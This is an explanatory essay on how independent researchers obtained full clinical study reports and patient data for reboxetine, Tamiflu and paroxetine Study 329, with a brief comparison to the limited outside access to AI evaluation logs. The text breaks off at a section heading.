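# Independent access to clinical study reports and patient-level trial data, and what it suggests for AI evaluation logs

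## What a drug trial leaves on file, and what outsiders used to see

A drug trial compares people who take the drug with people who take something else, usually a placebo (a dummy pill) or an older treatment. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) read the results and decide whether a company may sell the drug. Insurers and health services then decide whether to pay for it. The company that hopes to sell the drug usually runs the trials itself. This makes it the sponsor, the company or institution that starts, pays for and is responsible for a trial, and it usually holds the data.

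The sponsor of a drug trial gives regulators a clinical study report, a full account that often runs to thousands of pages with its appendices. Doctors, patients and independent researchers have mostly had only a much shorter article in a medical journal, and for some trials no article ever appeared. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) remarked in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* that few researchers outside the regulatory agencies had even heard of study reports. Outsiders have still obtained some of these reports, and sometimes also the patient-level data, which contain a separate record for each participant and are used to calculate every summary result. They can use this material to attempt a reanalysis, a new analysis of an existing trial's data, and check whether the published conclusion holds up.

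Tests of AI models also leave a file, the evaluation log, which is a machine record of the settings, tasks, transcripts, scores and errors. A transcript records one run step by step, with the prompts, the model's outputs and its calls to tools such as a command line. If the developer keeps it, the transcript also includes the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run counts as a success. Developers usually publish the scores, but only some outsiders have read the transcripts.

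### One bad reaction on its way to the journal

Suppose a 58-year-old man joins a trial of an antidepressant. In the third week he can hardly pass urine. He spends a night in hospital with a catheter and stops taking the tablets. At his next visit he tells the trial doctor, who records it on his case report form, where trial staff write down what happened to a participant before anyone codes it. The doctor notes when the problem began, how bad it was, whether the drug might have caused it and whether it was serious. In trials, "serious" has a fixed meaning that includes death, danger to life, lasting disability and a hospital stay, so his night in hospital makes the case serious. The clinic keeps his medical notes and a copy of the form, and the sponsor gets the form.

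A coder at the sponsor or a contractor then matches the doctor's words to a term from a standard dictionary, usually MedDRA (the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities), and enters that term in the dataset. MedDRA has separate terms for urinary retention, urinary hesitation and painful urination. If the doctor wrote "trouble urinating", the coder's choice among them matters a lot, but a reader who sees only the coded term cannot tell that there was a choice. Academic authors on the published article may never have handled the dataset. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009, and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contract research company. A decade later, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the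 Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that industry analysts were still commonly the only analysts in the 600 most-cited trials of those years, and that immediate access to both raw data and code was rare.

Next the statisticians count the events, and the table depends on how they group them. Six men with urinary retention and seven with urinary hesitation can appear as two small rows, as one row of thirteen, or only as part of the total for kidney and urinary problems. Someone also has to record why the man left the trial, and "adverse event" and "withdrew consent" put him in different tables.

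He should appear several times in the study report. He is counted in the tables of adverse events and withdrawals and has a line in the listings under his participant number. Because his case was serious, there should also be a narrative, a short account of its course. Regulators hold this report, and the FDA often has the dataset as well. In the journal article, he may be counted only in a total of serious events, or he may not appear at all. Articles often list only the events that affected more than a certain share of participants, such as 5 or 10 per cent, and cover the rest in a sentence about how well people tolerated the drug.

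A depression trial may measure benefit on two or three rating scales at half a dozen visits, which gives an author many results to choose from. The statistical analysis plan guards against this by fixing, before anyone knows the results, which outcomes the sponsor will analyse and how. Without the plan, a reader of the article cannot tell whether the headline result is the one the sponsor set out to test.

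### What is in a study report

Companies write study reports to ICH E3, an international guideline from 1995. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues, 2012), a report that follows this guideline contains the full protocol (the document that sets out how the trial is to run), the statistical analysis plan, summary results for benefit and harm on all outcomes, and individual patient data as listings, which are tables on a page. The guideline does not require the sponsor to include the electronic dataset, so someone who wants to recalculate a result from the listings may first have to turn hundreds of printed pages back into data.

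*Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) cites Doshi and Jefferson's analysis of 78 study reports. The median report had about 450 pages of text and main tables, and another 550 or so of listings. A journal article has perhaps ten pages. A study report's synopsis, the part most like an article, is typically about five pages long. The method is often the part that articles condense the most. The protocol of one trial of the antipsychotic aripiprazole had 53,713 words, while the methods section of the published article had 1,763.

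Even a full study report usually leaves out the completed case report forms. The documents the EMA released on 17 trials of anaemia drugs ran to 52,287 pages, with a median of 1,825 per trial. Most trials had protocols, analysis plans and anonymised listings, but *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency reduce reporting biases?* reports that none had a completed case report form. Readers could therefore check the counting but not whether the coding matched what the doctor had written.

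### How much the public versions leave out

The best measurement of the loss comes from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG). It assesses drugs and other treatments for the Federal Joint Committee, the main decision-making body of the country's statutory health insurance, and routinely asks manufacturers for their full study reports. It had received these reports for 101 trials in 16 assessments that it completed between 2006 and early 2011. The trials included nearly 70,000 patients. Most concerned depression or diabetes, and industry funded all of them.

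In the 2013 study, Wieseler and colleagues listed 1,080 outcomes in these trials that bear directly on how patients fare: deaths, clinical events such as strokes, symptoms, quality of life and harms. They looked up each one in the study report, in any journal article and in any registry report (the summaries of results that companies post online). An outcome counted as complete only if another researcher could put it straight into a meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of several trials. For a rating scale, that meant an effect with its margin of error, and for an event, the number and percentage of patients who had it. A document that gave the number of adverse events without the number of patients affected got no credit, because ten headaches in one patient and one headache in each of ten patients are different findings.

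By this test, the study reports had complete information on 86 per cent of the outcomes. Public sources (journal articles and registry reports combined) had it on 39 per cent, and journal articles alone on 23 per cent. Information on deaths was complete in every study report that covered them, and 53 per cent of the time in public sources. For serious adverse events, the figures were 88 per cent in study reports and 51 per cent in public sources, and for withdrawals because of adverse events, 91 and 72 per cent. The widest gap among the harms was for events of special interest for the condition or drug, such as suicidal behaviour in depression trials or severe low blood sugar in diabetes trials. Information on these was complete 84 per cent of the time in study reports and 27 per cent in public sources.

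One might suppose that the gap comes mainly from trials that nobody published. It mostly does not. Trials with no public document accounted for 13 per cent of all the outcomes, whereas 34 per cent were missing even though an article or registry report on the trial existed. Among the 86 trials with something in public, the study reports were complete on 87 per cent of outcomes and the public sources on 45. Nor did time help much. More and more trials had some public document, but the share of outcomes with complete public information stayed just under half from the late 1990s on. (Study reports have not always been good either. In the 14 trials with reports from before 1995, only 39 per cent of outcomes were complete.)

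Wieseler and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their sample. Companies had supplied the study reports voluntarily, and IQWiG never got a full one for 62 per cent of the trials in the assessments. The trials it had to leave out had appeared in journals more often than those it could include (76 per cent against 65), so the gap between study reports and journals may be somewhat smaller in general. They had also appeared less often in registries, so the gap between study reports and registries may be larger. The registry reports came from company websites and an industry database, before the current American reporting rules had much effect. Except for the drug reboxetine, the team did not examine how often the extra information would have changed the conclusion about a treatment.

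### Reboxetine

Several European countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, approved the antidepressant reboxetine in 1997. The FDA gave it preliminary approval in 1999 but refused final approval in 2001 after seeing the results of later trials in the US and Canada, citing "a lack of compelling evidence of efficacy". Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser (2010), in *Finding studies on reboxetine*, point out that this refusal had no effect on the European approvals, because no procedure existed to trigger a new review.

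When the Federal Joint Committee commissioned IQWiG to assess reboxetine and two other antidepressants, IQWiG asked reboxetine's manufacturer, Pfizer, to sign an agreement. It required Pfizer to list every trial of the drug it had sponsored, published or not; provide adequate documents, generally the study reports, on the trials IQWiG selected; and let IQWiG publish previously unpublished information. The list had to come first because a company that chooses which reports to send can reproduce the bias of the journals, even if the reports are longer than the articles. A complete list prevents this.

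Pfizer supplied a list of published trials and its European submission documents, but no complete list of the unpublished trials. IQWiG's own literature search found at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients, and it had usable data on only about 1,600 of them. In June 2009 it declined to base its assessment on that third of the patients and published a preliminary report that found no proof of benefit. In the accompanying press release, *Pfizer conceals study data* (2009), the institute's director, Peter Sawicki, accused the company of depriving patients and doctors of an informed choice. Pfizer maintained publicly that it had provided sufficient data, then handed over most of what was missing. By November IQWiG had 17 trials with about 5,100 patients. Its final report, based on nearly all the evidence, again found no proof of benefit and also found proof of harm.

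In *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010) assessed how the missing trials had affected the published evidence on the drug. They analysed 13 short-term trials that compared reboxetine with a placebo or with SSRIs, the most commonly prescribed class of antidepressants. Of the 4,098 patients, 3,033 (74 per cent) had been in trials whose main results were unpublished; in the placebo comparisons the share was 86 per cent. All the trials used the Hamilton scale, on which a higher score means worse depression. "Response" meant a fall in score of at least half, and "remission" meant a score of 10 or lower (8 in one trial).

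The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome on reboxetine divided by the odds in the comparison group. A value of 1 means no difference. A value above 1 favors reboxetine when the outcome is remission or response, and favors the comparison group when the outcome is a harm.

| Outcome and comparison | Published trials alone | All trials: odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
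| Remission, against placebo | Reboxetine better | No significant difference: 1.17 (0.91–1.51) |
| Response, against placebo | Reboxetine better | No significant difference: 1.24 (0.98–1.56), without one inpatient trial |
| Remission, against SSRIs | No significant difference | Reboxetine worse: 0.80 (0.67–0.96) |
| Response, against SSRIs | No significant difference | Reboxetine worse: 0.80 (0.67–0.95) |
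| Any adverse event, against placebo | No significant difference | Reboxetine worse: 2.14 (1.59–2.88) |
| Withdrawal because of adverse events, against placebo | No significant difference | Reboxetine worse: 2.21 (1.45–3.37) |
| Withdrawal because of adverse events, against fluoxetine (an SSRI) | No significant difference | Reboxetine worse: 1.79 (1.06–3.05) |

Published trials overstated the benefit over placebo by 99 to 115 per cent, so the odds ratio was about twice its value in the full set. They overstated the benefit over SSRIs by 19 to 23 per cent. Not every change in the table means that someone hid unfavourable results. In the fluoxetine row, Eyding and colleagues note, withdrawal rates were similar in the published and unpublished trials, and the result became significant mainly because the full set included more patients.

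Earlier reviews had reached more favourable conclusions about reboxetine. Two reviews of the placebo trials, each co-written by a sponsor's employee, covered only three of the eight placebo-controlled trials in the new analysis, although the relevant unpublished trials were already complete. A third review pooled the same trials against SSRIs, including the unpublished ones, and found no significant difference in response. Eyding and colleagues could not explain why its result differed from theirs, because it reported estimates and intervals without the underlying counts. The British guideline on depression, which relied on published studies, described reboxetine as superior to placebo and as effective as other antidepressants.

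The regulators did not accept the new verdict. British and European advisers reviewed the evidence again, and the British bulletin *Drug Safety Update* published their response, *Reboxetine* (2011), in September 2011. Their main objection was to the exclusion of the inpatient trial, which had only 52 patients. Eyding and colleagues had left it out of the pooled figure because its odds ratio for response, 11.43, was far out of line with the others, and including it made the results too varied to pool. The regulators held that an unusually good result is no reason to omit a valid study. Their own unpublished meta-analysis, which included that trial and other early studies from the original licence application, gave an odds ratio for response of 1.47 (1.10–1.97), a significant benefit over placebo. They thought the drug worked better in hospital patients and in severe depression, and judged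 that its benefits still outweighed its risks.

This is a serious objection, and it means that reboxetine is not a clear example of a useless drug being exposed. But the two sides' odds ratios, 1.24 and 1.47, are closer to each other than either is to the journals' figure, which was about 2.5 if the published trials roughly doubled the 1.24 of the full set. The bulletin also doesn't address the finding that reboxetine did worse than SSRIs. Eyding and colleagues had themselves suspected that the hospital setting explained the outlier, but said they would need individual patient data to test the idea, and they had study reports with only aggregated results.

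### The payer's leverage

Regulators can insist on seeing a company's data before they approve a drug. In Germany in 2009, IQWiG, which assessed drugs after approval, had no such right, and regulators that held the files often cited confidentiality when others asked for them. IQWiG's leverage was that its findings went to the committee that decides on reimbursement. It would not assume that the missing two-thirds of the data on reboxetine resembled the published third, so its finding was "no proof of benefit" for as long as Pfizer withheld the rest. The sums at stake were modest. Germans took about 6.7 million daily doses of reboxetine in 2008 at roughly two euros each, or some 13 million euros a year.

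The assessment also covered two other drugs, bupropion and mirtazapine. GlaxoSmithKline had supplied complete study reports on bupropion from the start, and IQWiG already credited the drug with a proven benefit in its *Preliminary report on antidepressants published* (2009). Essex Pharma had held back material on mirtazapine, so IQWiG attached a reservation to the results for that drug. Essex then supplied most of the reports, but according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the additional data did not change the conclusion on mirtazapine. Withheld data do not always conceal a failure, but people outside the company cannot know this until they see the data.

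It is hard to say how much of Pfizer's change of mind was due to the threat to reimbursement and how much to the headlines, though IQWiG credited public pressure. Leverage of this kind had failed before. Over the 16 assessments, companies had provided study reports for fewer than 40 per cent of the trials. When the maker of the inhaled insulin Exubera refused to cooperate, IQWiG turned to the EMA in 2007, which also refused. After the reboxetine report, the Federal Joint Committee planned to stop paying for the drug, and IQWiG called for a legal duty to publish that would also cover drugs already on the market.

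Much of this is now required by law for new drugs. Since 2011, Germany has required companies launching a new drug to submit a dossier that includes the full study reports, and if the evidence is incomplete, the drug's added benefit counts as unproven. Since January 2025, an EU regulation has required companies to submit published and unpublished evidence on new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, including study reports, protocols and analysis plans, for a joint European assessment.

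Both duties are owed to official assessors. Researchers whose requests were not tied to a reimbursement decision could only ask, and many did not think it worth the trouble. *Strategies for obtaining unpublished drug trial data* reports that the reviewers interviewed mostly expected companies to refuse. One recalled that several company representatives had told her the studies were too poor in quality to analyse. At first, the Cochrane reviewers who wanted the study reports on the influenza drug Tamiflu could also only ask.

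## Tamiflu: how Cochrane obtained the full study reports

The reviewers belonged to the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network of volunteers who review medical treatments and take no money from drug companies. One Cochrane group had worked since 1998 on the neuraminidase inhibitors, a class of influenza drugs. The Swiss company Roche sells one of them, oseltamivir, as a capsule called Tamiflu. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sells another, zanamivir, as an inhaled drug called Relenza.

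### The stockpiles and the ten trials behind them

Governments began buying Tamiflu in bulk around 2005. Human cases of H5N1 bird flu had increased since 2003, more than half of the known patients had died, and no vaccine would be ready at the start of a pandemic. Tamiflu is also a capsule, which is easier to hand out than an inhaler. Demand rose further, apparently because Roche warned governments that they could be sure of a supply only if they bought in advance (Hurt and Kelly, 2016, *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*).

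By 2009 the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu. Britain spent £424 million on about 40 million doses. *Lack of transparency in clinical trials* reports that Colombia bought more than a million doses in 2009 for about $16 million, and that most of them expired unused.

The US Department of Health and Human Services expected Tamiflu to cut hospital admissions and save lives, not just shorten a bout of flu by a day. Expert advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Australian regulator and the EMA credited it with reducing complications. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar traced most and perhaps all of these claims to a single meta-analysis. Kaiser and colleagues published it in 2003 with Roche's support, pooling ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s. Only two of the ten had appeared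 in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

The FDA reviewed the same trials and approved Tamiflu in 1999, but it concluded that Roche had not shown a reduction in complications and made the company say so on the label. In 2000 it cited Roche for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. The American pandemic plan therefore relied on a benefit that the FDA did not accept, and outsiders could not find out who was right.

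### Four years of requests

Cochrane had also relied on the 2003 analysis. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, a Japanese paediatrician wrote to ask how the group's earlier review could include eight unpublished trials its members had never seen. Tom Jefferson, who led the review, recalls that the team asked two Roche consultants who had worked on the analysis, and that the consultants referred the team to Roche.

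Jefferson first asked Roche for the data in September 2009 and needed it by October. Roche offered a confidentiality agreement that would have required the reviewers to treat all the data as confidential and keep the agreement itself secret, so they could not have told readers where their numbers came from. They declined to sign. On 8 October Roche gave a different reason for refusing: an independent group was starting a similar meta-analysis, and the two projects might conflict. In *Tamiflu*, Payne (2012) quotes Jefferson's reply that he did not see why this should lead to exclusivity.

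The team published its update in the medical journal *BMJ* that December without the data, and warned that its earlier evidence on complications might be unreliable. The *BMJ* and the British programme *Channel 4 News* reported on the missing trials. Roche then publicly promised to put full study reports for all ten trials on a password-protected site "within the coming days".

Roche sent about 3,200 pages, but it later said a full report on just one large trial runs to 2,000 to 3,000 pages. These were only the first chapters of the reports, without the protocols or the history of their amendments. The reviewers did not realise this at once, which is an easy mistake for people who have never seen a complete report. Roche afterwards cited their apparent satisfaction in March 2010 as a reason to send nothing more.

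*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* lists Roche's later reasons for not sharing the full reports. In August 2010 the company cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property, doubted the reviewers' independence and complained that they had copied journalists into the correspondence. By January 2011 it said the reviewers already had all the data they needed. In April it added that judging a drug's benefits and risks was the job of regulators.

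Some of this was reasonable. The team had copied in reporters, which it defended by saying that Tamiflu was a public health matter. It also accepted that Roche could fairly ask for its analysis plan, which it sent that December. The appeal to regulators was weaker. The EMA told the reviewers that it had never received the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had not asked for them.

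After a ruling by the European Ombudsman, the EMA agreed to open its files. In 2011 it sent the team what it had, which was tens of thousands of pages from incomplete reports on 16 trials. The reviewers found nothing commercially sensitive in them, although the agency had blacked out very little. They did find serious adverse events in trials whose journal articles had reported none. Meanwhile, their list of known trials had grown from 26 to 123, most of them sponsored by Roche.

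In October 2012 the *BMJ* made Tamiflu the centre of its open data campaign and set up a website showing the emails and letters between the Cochrane reviewers and Roche. GSK agreed to release 30 reports on zanamivir and supplied them early in 2013. Roche followed on 2 April 2013, when a manager emailed the Cochrane team to offer reports on "all 74 Roche sponsored trials". Roche would send them in batches over several months, after removing passages to protect patients and its own commercial interests (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*). The reviewers welcomed the offer cautiously because Roche had promised access before.

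This time Roche delivered the reports, by September. *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Torjesen, 2014) reports that the whole effort had taken four and a half years by the time the new review came out. No law had compelled Roche to release the reports, and nobody outside the company can say how much of its change was due to the published letters and how much to GSK's example.

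On 9 April 2014 the team put 107 study reports, from both companies and the EMA, on the public data repository Dryad. The announcement by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), *Complete set of 107 full clinical study reports are made available* (2014), lists two compressed files totalling about 1.3 gigabytes. Anyone could download them without applying or signing anything.

### Reading study reports instead of articles

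By then the team no longer used journal articles as evidence. It had compared the few published Tamiflu trials with the regulators' files and found that the articles reported harms differently from the files and left out details of how the trials were run. Most of the trials had no full article. If the team had used both kinds of source, the trials that Roche had chosen to publish would have been the best documented in the review. The reviewers still searched the journal databases, but only to check whether anyone other than the manufacturers had run a suitable trial. All the trials they included came from the manufacturers.

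*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) describes a two-stage review. The team first checked whether each trial had an appropriate design, meaning that patients were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo and had caught flu naturally, and 53 trials met these criteria. The team then extracted results and assessed the risk of bias with forms it had built for study reports, and included 46 trials in the formal analysis. Of these, 20 tested oseltamivir in 9,623 people and 26 tested zanamivir in 14,628.

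Many of the trials had weaknesses. In 11 oseltamivir studies the placebo did not look identical to the drug, so some patients and doctors may have guessed who was taking the drug. Many participants dropped out of the oseltamivir studies or were missing from the results. Even the study reports for half of the oseltamivir trials and most of the zanamivir trials did not describe the random assignment well enough to rule out biased allocation. The placebos may also have contained active substances, which could hide a side effect by causing it in both groups.

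A study report still presents the trial as its sponsor designed it. None of these trials had defined pneumonia or the other complications, so the full reports contained no definitions either. The tables also kept the company's patient groupings. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, pointed out that the team had aggregate results but not the electronic patient-level data. The team could not sort the patients into new groups and rerun the analysis of how long each one stayed ill.

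### What the 2014 review found

Jefferson and colleagues confirmed that the drugs relieve symptoms sooner, though only by a modest amount. They analysed everyone whom the trials had assigned to a group, whether or not tests later showed that they had influenza. Oseltamivir relieved adults' symptoms 16.8 hours sooner than placebo (95% confidence interval 8.4–25.1), cutting the time from 7 days to 6.3. It relieved symptoms 29 hours sooner in otherwise healthy children but made no measurable difference in children with asthma. Zanamivir relieved adults' symptoms about 14 hours sooner.

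The review contradicted the 2003 analysis on hospital admissions. The risk differed by 0.15 percentage points between adults on oseltamivir and adults on placebo, with an interval from −0.78 to 0.91. The data could not exclude a reduction of 0.8 points, which would be a large effect because only one or two flu patients in a hundred went to hospital even on placebo. The review therefore removed the support for the earlier claim, but it did not show that the drug fails to reduce admissions.

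The results on complications were more mixed. Oseltamivir did not significantly reduce complications that were serious or led patients to leave the trial. It did reduce pneumonia by one case for every 100 adults treated, but these cases were reported by patients and not confirmed by X-ray. In the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant. Nor did the drug significantly reduce bronchitis, sinusitis or ear infections. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials "do not settle the question" of complications. The accompanying press statement, CEBM's *The BMJ and Cochrane call on government and health policy decision makers*, went a little further and said there was no good evidence for the claims.

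The review confirmed two known side effects, nausea and vomiting. For every 28 adults treated, one extra person felt nauseous, and for every 22, one extra person vomited. One extra child vomited for every 19 treated.

The psychiatric findings count against the drug's safety, but they are the least secure in the review. In trials of healthy people taking oseltamivir to prevent flu, psychiatric events were 1.06 percentage points more common in the drug group. The confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 2.76 points, so there might be one extra case in every 36 people or one in every 1,500. Psychiatric events also increased with dose in two treatment trials (P = 0.038). However, the team tested dozens of outcomes, so a few results that strong would be expected by chance alone.

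The prevention trials also mattered for pandemic planning, because the World Health Organization (WHO) had proposed to contain an emerging pandemic by giving Tamiflu to whole populations. Tamiflu lowered the risk of flu with symptoms by about 3 percentage points for individuals and 13.6 points in households where someone was already ill. But it had no significant effect on infection without symptoms, and the trials had not shown that it stops people passing on the virus. These findings supported the FDA, which had never approved Tamiflu for preventing transmission.

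### The same trials, patient by patient

A second team published a different account nine months later. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) analysed nine treatment trials with 4,328 patients, comprising the trials behind the Cochrane figures for adults and one more. Roche supplied the individual patient records and paid for the work through an unrestricted grant to a foundation, the Multiparty Group for Advice on Science. According to the acknowledgements, which CEBM (2015) reproduces, neither Roche nor the foundation had any role in the analysis or the decision to publish.

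With the records, Dobson and colleagues could separate out the patients whose tests confirmed infection. Their main results on benefit come from these patients, and their results on harm come from everyone who took the treatment. The table shows these results beside the Cochrane results for adults.

| Outcome in treatment trials | Jefferson and colleagues: everyone assigned to a group | Dobson and colleagues: infected patients for benefits, everyone treated for harms |
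|---|---|---|
| Time to relief of symptoms | 16.8 hours shorter | 25.2 hours shorter |
| Admission to hospital | No significant difference | 0.6% on oseltamivir, 1.7% on placebo; risk ratio 0.37 (0.17–0.81) |
| Chest complications | Unconfirmed pneumonia 1 point lower; not significant with a detailed diagnostic form | Cases needing antibiotics: 4.9% on oseltamivir, 8.7% on placebo; risk ratio 0.56 (0.42–0.75) |
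| Nausea | 3.7 points higher | 3.7 points higher |
| Vomiting | 4.6 points higher | 4.7 points higher |
| Psychiatric events | Increased with dose in two trials | No effect found |

The teams agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Their figures for nausea and vomiting are almost identical. When Dobson and colleagues included the uninfected patients, the time saved fell from 25.2 hours to 17.8, one hour from Cochrane's result. The teams disagreed on psychiatric events partly because Dobson and colleagues looked only at treatment with the standard dose, while the Cochrane signals came from the prevention trials and from a comparison with a double dose.

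### Whom to count

The case for analysing infected patients is that oseltamivir blocks an enzyme of the influenza virus, but about a third of the people in these trials turned out not to have influenza. If the drug can't help them, including them makes any effect on the rest look smaller. The patient records fit this account. Hurt and Kelly note that people with a flu-like illness but no influenza got no benefit, which counts against the Cochrane team's view that the drug has some non-specific effect on symptoms.

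A counterargument is that doctors often have to prescribe the drug before they have a test result, because patients need to start it within about two days of falling ill. The average effect across everyone treated is therefore closer to what doctors can expect when they prescribe it.

The other, more serious argument is statistical. Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but a subgroup stays comparable only if the treatment cannot affect who belongs to it. Roche's trials confirmed infection either by growing the virus from a sample or by finding a fourfold rise in antibodies some weeks later. Jefferson and colleagues found that fewer patients on oseltamivir had such a rise (a risk ratio of 0.92). Suppose two infected men, one on oseltamivir and one on placebo, are admitted to hospital, and the laboratory fails to grow the virus from either. The man on placebo develops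 antibodies and counts as infected. The man on oseltamivir may not, in which case the analysis leaves out his admission.

A few such cases could matter because admissions were so rare. Hurt and Kelly report that the result was based on 9 hospital admissions among 1,591 infected patients on oseltamivir and 22 among 1,302 on placebo. By a rough calculation, five more admissions in the oseltamivir group would have made the difference non-significant. The counts also included admissions for any cause, not just flu.

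In *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023) later tested whether the choice of patients affected the result. Among infected patients in Roche's trials, oseltamivir halved the risk of hospital admission (risk ratio 0.50, interval 0.25–0.97). When they counted everyone assigned to a group in those trials, the ratio was 0.68 and the interval included no effect (0.40–1.14), so the choice of patients alone can make a significant result non-significant. The comparison cannot show which result is nearer the truth, because dilution and misclassified patients would both raise the ratio.

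The two groups also disagreed about what to count as a complication. Dobson and colleagues counted chest complications for which a doctor prescribed antibiotics more than 48 hours after the patient entered the trial. A prescription is a definite event in a record, but it depends on the doctor's habits as well as the patient's illness. Jefferson and colleagues put more weight on whether anyone had verified the diagnosis. More complete data could not settle this disagreement, because the trials had no set criteria for a chest infection.

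Hurt and Kelly are useful judges here because they favour the drug, and Kelly had co-written the editorial that *The Lancet* published with the Dobson analysis. They found the analysis's results on admissions and antibiotics less convincing than those on symptoms, but they also thought critics had been too quick to dismiss the work as the manufacturer's. In *Study suggests Tamiflu reduces length of symptoms, complications, and hospital admissions*, a release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Dobson's team called the evidence of benefit compelling but wrote that whether the benefit outweighed the nausea and vomiting needed careful consideration.

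The Cochrane analysis is also easier for others to check, because the reports behind its figures are on a public server, whereas Roche gave the records behind the Dobson figures to one team.

### Newer trials and sicker patients

Hanula and colleagues added several large trials that Roche had not sponsored. Across 15 trials and 6,166 infected patients aged 12 or over, they found no significant reduction in first admissions (risk ratio 0.79, interval 0.48 to 1.29). Patients at high risk fared no differently, though the numbers were small. The earlier advantage in Roche's trials may reflect the antibody problem. Hanula and colleagues also offer other explanations. Modern genetic tests detect milder infections than viral culture does, and resistance to the drug has increased since the 1990s.

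Eight of the 15 entries in this meta-analysis came from previously unpublished reports that Cochrane and the *BMJ* had made public. The Cochrane team had not requested the reports for this study. To find out which hospital patients actually had influenza, Hanula and colleagues looked up the serious adverse event narratives and matched each participant number to the laboratory results elsewhere in the report. The work is slow, but it shows that researchers can use a full study report to answer some patient-level questions without the electronic dataset, at least when the event is rare.

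Finding out whether Tamiflu reduces hospital admissions would take a far larger trial. Hanula and colleagues calculate that if 1 per cent of untreated patients are admitted, researchers would have to enrol 30,716 people to reliably detect a 30 per cent reduction.

None of these trials covers people who are already seriously ill, although governments had bought the drug partly for them. Doctors routinely give such patients oseltamivir, so a trial that gave half of them a placebo would be hard to justify. The evidence for these patients is therefore observational. Hurt and Kelly describe an analysis, also funded by Roche, of more than 29,000 patients from 78 studies of the 2009 pandemic. Adults who started treatment within two days of falling ill had half the odds of dying that untreated adults had (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.37–0.67). Bai, Srivastava and colleagues compared 11,073 hospital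 patients in *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization* (2025). They found that the death rate was 1.8 percentage points lower with early oseltamivir, after adjusting for other differences.

Such studies can mislead, because doctors choose whom to treat and patients have to survive long enough to get the drug. Bai and colleagues call for trials. Still, the Cochrane result for mild flu does not rule out a benefit in severe flu, and the reviewers had written that they were unsure whether their findings would apply in a pandemic.

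In its 2024 guidelines, WHO roughly follows this division, conditionally recommending oseltamivir for severe influenza and advising against it for non-severe influenza.

### Stockpiles, the essential medicines list and a lawsuit

When the 2014 review appeared, the *BMJ* and Cochrane asked governments whether they would make the same decision to stockpile again. Torjesen reported that the findings implied England's health department had wasted more than £500 million on the two drugs and should not replace them when they expired. Stockpiling continued, however, and *Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza* (2016), a summary by the Cochrane team for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, described considerable stocks around the world. Hurt and Kelly defended stockpiling because of the evidence on deaths, but wanted hospitals to hold the drug because distribution from central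 stores had been slow in 2009.

The WHO added oseltamivir to its list of essential medicines shortly before 2012. In 2017 it moved the drug from the core list to the complementary list and limited its listed use to severely ill patients in hospital.

In 2014 Jefferson also sued Roche in Maryland under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. He alleges that Roche got the government to buy the stockpile by misleading it about what Tamiflu could do in a pandemic. Roche asked the court to dismiss the suit, but in September 2020 a federal judge allowed it to go ahead.

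## Paroxetine Study 329: a published trial reanalysed from its patient records

The Cochrane reviewers worked from study reports and never saw completed case report forms. Another group of outsiders saw about a third of these forms for Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine. Paroxetine is an SSRI that GSK sells as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. A journal of child psychiatry had published the trial in 2001, but critics thought the article misrepresented the results. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial from the company's records.

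### The trial and its protocol

SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GSK in 2000, ran the trial at ten centres in the United States and two in Canada. Between 1994 and 1997 the investigators enrolled 275 adolescents aged 12 to 18 with major depression, whose current episode had lasted more than a year on average. They excluded anyone who had a definite suicide plan or had attempted suicide during the current episode. They used a computer-generated list to assign 93 patients to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to a placebo. Treatment lasted eight weeks, and every patient had a weekly supportive session. Patients who completed the eight weeks could continue for another six months.

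The protocol named two primary outcomes, which are the results a trial sets out to test. Both used the Hamilton scale, as the reboxetine trials had. They were the average change in score over the eight weeks and the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or lower. The planners also recorded that they considered a 4-point difference between drug and placebo meaningful. The secondary outcomes included the depression items of a diagnostic interview, the clinician's overall impression, three questionnaires on daily functioning, self-esteem and health, and the number of patients who later relapsed.

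### How the article reached "effective"

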